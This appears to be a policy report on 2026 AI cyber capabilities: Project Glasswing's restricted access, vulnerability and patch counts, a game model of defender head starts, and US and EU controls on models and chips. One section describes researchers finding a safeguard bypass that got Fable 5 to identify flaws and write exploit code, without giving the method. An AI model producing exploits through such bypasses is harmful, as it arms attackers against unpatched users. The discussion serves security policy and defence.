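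Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which is further evidence that a company cannot easily sell those improvements without the hacking ability. The ability was also easy to use. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one in the morning. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers were most concerned by the model's ability to combine several small weaknesses into a complete attack.

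### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners. They were the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could search their own and open-source software for flaws, and test their defences by trying to break in.

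Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

The model stayed on servers run by Anthropic and three cloud companies. Partners never received the weights, so Anthropic could cut off anyone who misused the model. The launch announcement did not explain how Anthropic would check what partners were doing with the model.

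Outsiders can track the model's results more easily than they can track how it is used. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes for the flaws it finds in open-source software. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but anyone who later sees the document can confirm that it matches. Anthropic can therefore prove that it knew about a flaw on a given date without revealing the flaw to attackers.

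On 2 June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

### What the head start produced

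Mozilla had the clearest success. Opus 4.6 had earlier led it to fix 22 security flaws in Firefox. With an early version of Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 in time for Firefox 150 (Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*), before the public could use any model of that class. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every one of these flaws. A patient intelligence service could therefore have found them too, which makes the result more important for defence.

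The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other partners found a total of more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity. The update does not give the total number of flaws the partners had repaired.

The figures for open-source software are more complete and less impressive. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all its models as of 2 November:

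| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Most of the reported findings, 3,225 of them, went straight to maintainers without an independent check, and some may be false alarms.

A week later, the security company VulnCheck reached a harsher verdict. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that maintainers had received another 4,866 reports not marked as fixed.

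Both counts of repairs, 629 and 217, come from Anthropic. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that 629 is the number of reported flaws for which maintainers have since published a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed". The larger figure is the better measure of repair, but it is only 12% of the flaws reported. Both figures leave out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, and most of Mozilla's 271.

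Garrity is less convincing about duplicates. The ledger listed two in September and more than 1,600 in November, which he took as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that the company had already entered in the ledger, so the duplicates show poor record-keeping rather than rediscovery. An earlier analysis by VulnCheck offers better evidence of rediscovery. It found several patches that maintainers had published before Anthropic reported the flaws they fixed.

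Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities he could credit to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was overstated. But a successful head start could also explain the low number, since defenders found these flaws first and many had patches by the time anyone published the details. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has a commercial interest in the subject, though its numbers match Anthropic's.

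### Why repair is slower than discovery

Anthropic can search for flaws by running thousands of copies of a model at once. Every later step needs people, starting with confirming that a flaw is real. This is easy for mistakes that corrupt a program's memory, because a standard tool detects the corruption unambiguously. All 112 flaws of this kind that Opus 4.6 had sent to Firefox were genuine. Other reports need an expert's judgement. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that its staff and contractors had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates.

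The new service lets maintainers request scans and judge the results themselves, which shifts the work of checking findings to people who may have even less time. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a tool that programs use to transfer data over the internet. According to Poireault, Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic and examined 34. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision. Curl is only one project, and its code may be cleaner than most. But the model also tends to overrate the severity of its findings. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

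A maintainer who accepts a report still has to write a patch, and many maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code move faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests fixes, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

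AI can write both exploits and patches, but its patches are less reliable. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Few patches passed. The models often closed one route and left another open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause. Six deliberately difficult cases are weak evidence about routine flaws, and the study did not test Mythos. Still, the same error rate hurts a defender more than an attacker, because an exploit has to work only once, while a patch must block every attack on the flaw and leave the rest of the program working.

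A published patch protects only the people who install it, and some cannot. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* quotes a warning about hundreds of millions of devices with built-in software that nobody can easily update. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Anthropic found that a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw.

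### From restricted access to general sale

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, the public version, Claude Fable 5, and the restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model. When someone asks Fable for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners and a few other defenders could use Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards.

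The two announcements came only a week apart. Anthropic may have been about to finish its safeguards, or it may have decided to accept weaker ones than it had described. It tested Fable internally and through outside attackers before release. The company also had a commercial reason to hurry, since Fable cost twice as much as its Opus models. The public waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model and longer for one that would hack.

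Anthropic deliberately set the filters conservatively, so they also sent some legitimate security work to the weaker model. The company has since widened access for defenders. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. On 6 October, Anthropic made Glasswing part of a broader scheme with three levels of access, and any security professional can apply.

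OpenAI arrived at a similar system. In June it announced Project Daybreak, in which it works with partners to find and patch flaws. It also gives vetted security researchers versions of its models with fewer restrictions. It set stricter limits for Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber risk. On 1 September, OpenAI said everyone would soon be able to use Astra, but only a small group of testers would get its strongest hacking abilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). During testing, Astra had found two previously unknown flaws and combined them.

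When a request looks suspicious, a Fable user gets an answer from a weaker model, while Astra may stop working. In OpenAI's own applications, the user may have to review the flagged action before the task continues. If a customer's software uses Astra directly, the task ends. OpenAI warned that this could interrupt long tasks unrelated to security, and accepted that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. Neither company fully controlled its schedule, because the US government also restricted access in 2026, through a suspension in June and limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

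### A model of the head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to study how long defenders should have a new model to themselves. The AI company moves first, choosing the number of rounds during which only the defender has the model. The defender and an adversary then race over the same software flaws.

In each week-long round, a player attempts one step on one flaw. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The adversary must find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack in every later round. Once a patch is out, the adversary can also build an exploit from it. Each step succeeds with some probability, which is higher for a player with a better model.

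A simplified version leaves out the route through the patch. A step that succeeds with probability p in each round takes 1/p rounds on average. The defender needs three such steps and then one round to ship, for an average of 3/p + 1 rounds. The adversary needs two such steps and then one round to strike, for an average of 2/p + 1.

| Success rate per step | Defender ships after | Adversary strikes after | Chance the adversary strikes before the patch ships |
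|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 7 rounds | 5 rounds | 70% |
| 0.8 for both | 4.75 rounds | 3.5 rounds | 78% |
| 0.8 for the defender, 0.5 for the adversary | 4.75 rounds | 5 rounds | 41% |

Giving both sides the better model shortens the adversary's average lead from 2 rounds to 1.25 but makes the adversary more likely to strike first. With the better model, steps rarely fail, so luck matters less and the adversary, which has fewer steps, usually wins. The defender gains substantially only when it has the better model and the adversary does not. An embargo, which keeps the model from both sides, leaves their positions unchanged.

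The same arithmetic works with the rates that Landolt and colleagues estimated for real models.

| Who has which model | Defender ships after | Adversary strikes after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 12.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 8.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 12.7 weeks |

On these estimates, moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview helped the adversary more than the defender, mainly because it raised the chance of building an exploit in a given week from 14% to 26%. An immediate public release would have turned a nearly even race into one that the adversary usually won.

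The full game also includes the weeks after a patch ships. Users install it gradually and take about nine weeks to finish, during which the adversary can still attack the rest. The company's payoff is

U = u − cℓ

where u is the defender's welfare, c is the cost to the company of each week's delay, and ℓ is the number of weeks for which it keeps the model from the adversary. With two flaws in play, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, or 168 days. Compared with immediate release, it reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. A window of some length was best in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on the models involved.

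The length of the window is much less certain than the direction. With one flaw instead of two, the best window falls to 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what delay costs a company, so they chose a value from the range where the best choice was neither to release at once nor to wait until the end. A company that expected to lose more sales would choose a shorter window.

The success rates are estimates from GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results to five copies of the model, each instructed to act as a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and asked each for its estimates. The simulations varied the rates by as much as these simulated experts disagreed, but the true uncertainty is likely to be larger because copies of one model probably share the same mistakes. The conclusion that a head start helps doesn't depend on the exact rates.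 It depends only on the defender having more steps to complete than the attacker and on the model speeding up the work.

The assumptions about the players matter more. The game has one defender, who protects everyone and receives the AI model immediately, whereas Glasswing's partners were a small share of the world's defenders. The game also has at most three flaws, but maintainers received thousands of reports and could not work on them all at once. Landolt and colleagues found that the rates of writing and testing patches mattered most, and these are the stages where Glasswing's reports piled up. A head start spent mostly on discovery therefore achieves less than the game predicts, and the money Anthropic gives to maintainers may help more than extra weeks of secrecy.

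Finally, the adversary in the game cannot get a comparable model elsewhere until the window closes. A 168-day window from 7 April would have ended on 22 September. Commey cites an estimate that open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match the hacking ability of closed ones, so a much longer window would protect few people. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between AI companies for later work.

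### Disputes over access and motives

Restricted release lets a company decide which organisations go without the best defensive tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The first partners included some of the world's richest companies, and security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use the model while smaller competitors waited. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* describes the programme as a barrier to Anthropic's own competitors too, because it ties large customers to Anthropic.

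The best defence of the choice is that a few companies' software runs on most of the world's computers. When Microsoft fixes Windows or the Linux Foundation's members fix Linux, they also protect people outside Glasswing. This justifies admitting software makers first, but it is a weaker reason for admitting a bank, whose fixes to its own systems mainly protect itself and its customers. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, which would address the complaint about favouritism better than adding more partners.

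Small defenders gained less. A hospital without a security team can't use a model that finds flaws. It depends on suppliers to send patches and on its own staff to install them, and it may be worse off while it waits. According to CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance and two other security groups warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who use AI to find flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Anthropic replies that other developers will soon have similar models, so the choice is between a partial head start and none. That argument is persuasive for the first few months, but it doesn't justify slow vetting afterwards, and the October scheme came half a year after the launch.

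Each new partner also adds to the risk of a leak. By June more than 200 companies and governments had access, and an intruder who stole one partner's login could have used the model as that partner. Hosting the model limits the damage, because Anthropic can cancel a login but could not recall stolen weights. Anthropic and its contractors also hold details of several thousand unpatched flaws, which would be valuable to any intelligence service. Nobody can learn these details from the ledger's hashes, but an intruder could still steal the files that contain them.

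Sceptics suspected marketing from the start. Some compared the announcement with OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, and others guessed that Anthropic was withholding the model because it was too expensive to run. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but thought the caution was justified. He looked up the OpenBSD repair and found a new check among lines that were about 27 years old. Together with Mozilla's repairs and the British tests, this is much stronger evidence than OpenAI offered in 2019.

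The model's ability was real, but Anthropic also profited from advertising it. It announced the June expansion at about the same time as it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. Publicly available models had begun to overload maintainers before Anthropic restricted its strongest one. Willison quoted maintainers who were receiving many good AI-written reports before Mythos Preview was announced, including Stenberg, who was spending hours a day on them.

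## The US government's controls on access to models and chips

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic decided who could use its strongest hacking model. In June the US government began to make such decisions too. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two newly released models and persuaded OpenAI to offer a new model only to customers that officials had approved. The government has controlled exports of advanced chips for longer, and in November it extended those controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

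### The events of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to submit their most capable models for a security review before release. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The final version cut the review from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Participation is voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require developers to obtain a licence or clearance, according to another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026).

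Ten days later the government blocked two models under a different law. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given selected defenders Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic then disabled the models for everyone. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, and the ban also applied to its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

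On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable remained unavailable for a few more days, even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, because officials had based the exemption on who would use the model rather than on its safeguards.

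On the same day, OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 approved customers. It did this at the government's request, without a published legal order. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, but it accepted that combining the model with other tools might create unforeseen risks. The company hoped such a process would not become "the long-term default", according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI expected to widen access within weeks.

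The Commerce Department ended the Anthropic directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026), and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour that had worried officials. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the reported method over 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered both "extraordinarily strong". This makes it harder to explain why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

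Anthropic also promised to give agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them about serious bypasses, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. In a letter quoted in Alberto's *Fable is Back*, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". Alberto objects that circumstances always change in AI, so the government kept a nearly open-ended power over later releases.

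### How export law reached a hosted model

BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, can use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular transactions, bypassing the public list of controlled items. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. It had not previously used one to cut off every foreigner from a product.

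The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military intelligence, which lets BIS demand a licence if three conditions hold:

1. The item falls under the export regulations.
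2. Somebody exports it, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a country. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.
3. There is an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to military-intelligence work, or to a military-intelligence organisation, in a country of concern such as China or Russia.

The risk of diversion was the easiest of these to support. BIS does not have to show that diversion has already happened, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding a factual basis. The 2025 espionage campaign, in which a Chinese state group used Claude, also supports the finding. But the risk that Chinese or Russian spies will obtain the models does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a Canadian bookkeeper. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which BIS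 used these grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

It was less clear that Fable fell under the regulations at all. They define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. Earlier rules had covered a model's weights, a file that somebody can copy and carry away. The letter apparently treated the model itself as the controlled technology, which the department had never done.

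Treating remote use as an export was also new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that a customer who uses software over the internet, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, does not receive an export. For example, an engineer in Toronto who uses an American company's bridge-design program through a web browser gets a drawing but never a copy of the program. By the reasoning of the June letter, she would receive an export as soon as she had access to Fable, even though the weights never left Anthropic's servers. Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS did not yet have that power.

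BIS could have taken a narrower approach. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency could publish technical limits in a category it keeps for new technologies, so that every developer would know which models caused concern. Publishing limits would take longer than sending a private letter, but it would treat competitors alike and let them plan.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a product built on Fable, sued the government in a federal court in Washington. According to The Next Web (2026), it filed its complaint on 23 June, asked the judge to cancel the directive and said it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion argued the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The department withdrew the directive a week later, before any ruling. Courts usually dismiss a case once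 the dispute is over, although Legion could have argued that the department had reserved the right to do the same thing again. No later judgment on the merits has come to light, so it remains unsettled whether the government can legally treat remote use as an export.

### Was the danger real?

The government said it feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, had found a method that led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Concerns about the finding reached senior officials. The House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) summary of the executive order describes the wider worry that such models can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help.

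Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. It tested other models on the same flaws, and many weaker ones could identify them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. No tester had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic also argued that a rule against releasing any model with a narrow bypass would stop all new releases, since no developer can make a model impossible to trick.

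Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those other public models already present. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. He also said that if the administration wanted to beat China in AI, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". This is one opinion, from someone who works for an AI security company, but it gives Anthropic's technical argument some outside support.

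The dispute is about marginal risk, and Anthropic has the better case there. If a spy could get the same result from a Chinese model, removing Fable delayed the spy very little. But the comparison covers only the flaws described in the Amazon report. Officials could reasonably have wondered whether a variation of the method would unlock much more, since the model had been out for only three days and nobody outside Anthropic had had much time to check.

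That uncertainty could justify a short pause while experts checked, but it justifies a shutdown that lasted until the end of the month less well. It also hardly explains the action against Mythos 5, whose users already had permission to use abilities that Fable blocked. The defenders among them lost access to those abilities for two weeks.

Some observers suspected that officials held a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove recounts a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, though OpenAI kept more control over how it complied.

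The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed to score each one on four questions, in a framework it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does an attacker need to make use of it?
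- How easily can an attacker learn the method?

The Amazon finding would score low on the first question if Anthropic's comparison is right. That score measures marginal risk, so it will fall as public models improve.

### How vetting works now

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had begun to decide which organisations could use new frontier models. One source said that companies would need explicit government approval for their early-access partners. The administration had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and fix software flaws. A source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of approving access. A White House official denied this, saying that companies alone decide when and how widely to release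 a model.

Both accounts may be partly right. The executive order gives officials no power to forbid a release, but a company that had just seen Anthropic lose its best product for more than two weeks had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026) gives the clearest public account of the formal process. Under the order, national-security agencies build classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers to provide these "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before any trusted partner receives them. Trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get access before the public, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

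The White House completed a detailed framework for testing AI models by 3 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted it published. The largest companies had seen the rules, but most open-source developers had not. A start-up that doesn't know what the government will test cannot prepare, and may lose a month that a larger competitor has already planned for.

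*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it. Two reasons to exempt them are that they were less capable than the best American hosted models and that a voluntary American process has little influence over developers in China. But review before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. If one reaches the level of capability that worried officials in June, the framework as described would not prompt its developer to submit it for review.

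The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The NSA also has an interest in the models themselves, because it breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence and could use them for that. The federation wants the tests assessed by federally funded research centres, which already hold security clearances and take no money from AI developers. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because a water company that the government turns down currently cannot tell what it lacks. Outside assessment would take extra time and money, but the contracts and secure buildings already exist.

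Government testers may also have become less independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. The centre's favourable view of Fable's safeguards was useful in June because it was a technical judgement from outside Anthropic. Such a judgement carries less weight if the testers answer to the officials who negotiate with the company.

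### Early reporting and the European Union's powers

A government can also learn about a dangerous ability without deciding who may use it. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes an early-warning system modelled partly on the way researchers report software flaws. A developer, an agency or an independent researcher who finds a worrying ability would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies that can act on them. For example, if a developer found that an unreleased model could take over the control systems of water plants, the agency responsible for protecting infrastructure could warn operators and help them repair their systems before any such model went on sale.

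IAPS asks Congress to appoint the coordinator, fund more government testing and strengthen developers' duty to report. Developers would open a channel for outside researchers, prepare plans for responding to reports, and agree with the government on a common vocabulary so that everyone understands how urgent a report is. Some of this exists in voluntary form. Anthropic has promised early access and prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and the executive order created a clearinghouse, though it covers software flaws rather than the abilities of AI models.

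Early reporting places little burden on legitimate users because it takes nothing away from them. It gives defenders more time for repairs but does not by itself delay adversaries. It also gathers descriptions of dangerous abilities in one office, which would interest spies. The Amazon finding reached the government quickly, but there was no shared way to assess it. In June, a reporting system with agreed levels of urgency might have let officials compare Fable with other models before they acted.

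The European Union has stronger formal powers than the American order provides. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to test the models itself. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

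The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations to train. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The early-reporting duty depends on the amount of computing rather than the discovery of a dangerous ability, so a developer that trained a smaller model with unusual hacking skill might not have to notify anyone.

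Developers who publish a model's weights still have these duties if the model poses systemic risk, so the EU's rules cover a kind of model that the American framework reportedly leaves out. But a withdrawal order cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which limits the Commission's ability to act before release. The Act's main advantage over the June letter is that developers can read the rules in advance and challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Anthropic said in June that it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases if the process were transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

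### Chips and rented computing

Developers train and run large models on thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design the best of these chips. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict their sale to China by requiring licences. A year later it extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. Greenberg Traurig (2026), a law firm, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security restated this requirement on 31 May 2026. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence for advanced chips, just as its parent in Shanghai does.

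In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and also covered the weights of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Published weights were exempt, so the rule protected the best models from export and theft but did not stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

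The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation. It formally abolished most of the rule in November 2026, including the category that specifically controlled model weights, the file that contains a model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Five months earlier, the department had treated mere use of a model as an export. BIS could still send a developer another private letter.

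A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register still lets companies apply to sell certain chips to China, subject to conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also check its own customers to prevent prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely.

Some restricted chips reach China through other countries. In February 2025 Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. Singapore's government said some of the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain restricted NVIDIA chips. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. This range suggests that diversion was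 substantial, though its exact scale is uncertain.

A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay outside China. For example, it might pay a data centre in Malaysia to train a model and then download the weights. Under opinions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published since 2009, remote use alone was not an export. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the existing restrictions, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

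The rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, and it applies if a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later decides to serve Chinese ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

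The US controls treat computing as significant when its total processing performance exceeds 12 million. A chip's score on this measure is roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer would need to train a leading model quickly.

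BIS adds up the computing in data centres that operate as a linked whole, which prevents an operator from splitting one cluster into several small ones on paper. A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but it could work well for running many copies of a finished model. The rule also depends on what the supplier knows, so a Chinese buyer has a reason to hide its identity by using a company registered elsewhere.

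The same rule introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the stated grounds that the chips could be diverted. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The burden therefore falls mainly on local organisations. A Brazilian university, for example, may have to wait for a licence that an American cloud company building in Brazil would not need.

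### Controlling an object and controlling a service

The November rule deals with remote use without calling it an export. It relies on BIS's existing control over the movement and use of the chips, and whether the supplier needs a licence depends on who the data centre's customers are. This gives the rule a sounder legal basis than the June letter had, because BIS has a physical item to license.

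Chips are also easier to count than uses of a model. A manufacturer knows how many chips it has made, customs officers can inspect shipments, and a buyer who loses a shipment must find another. A model on a server can answer another customer without producing anything physical to inspect. But the model's provider sees each request as it arrives and can cut off a customer within minutes, while a chipmaker normally can't track a chip once someone resells it.

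| What the government controls | What officials can count | Can the supplier stop later use? | Likely way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Units shipped | Usually not | Resale through another country |
| Rented computing | Chips that serve a customer | Yes | A front company, or several small providers |
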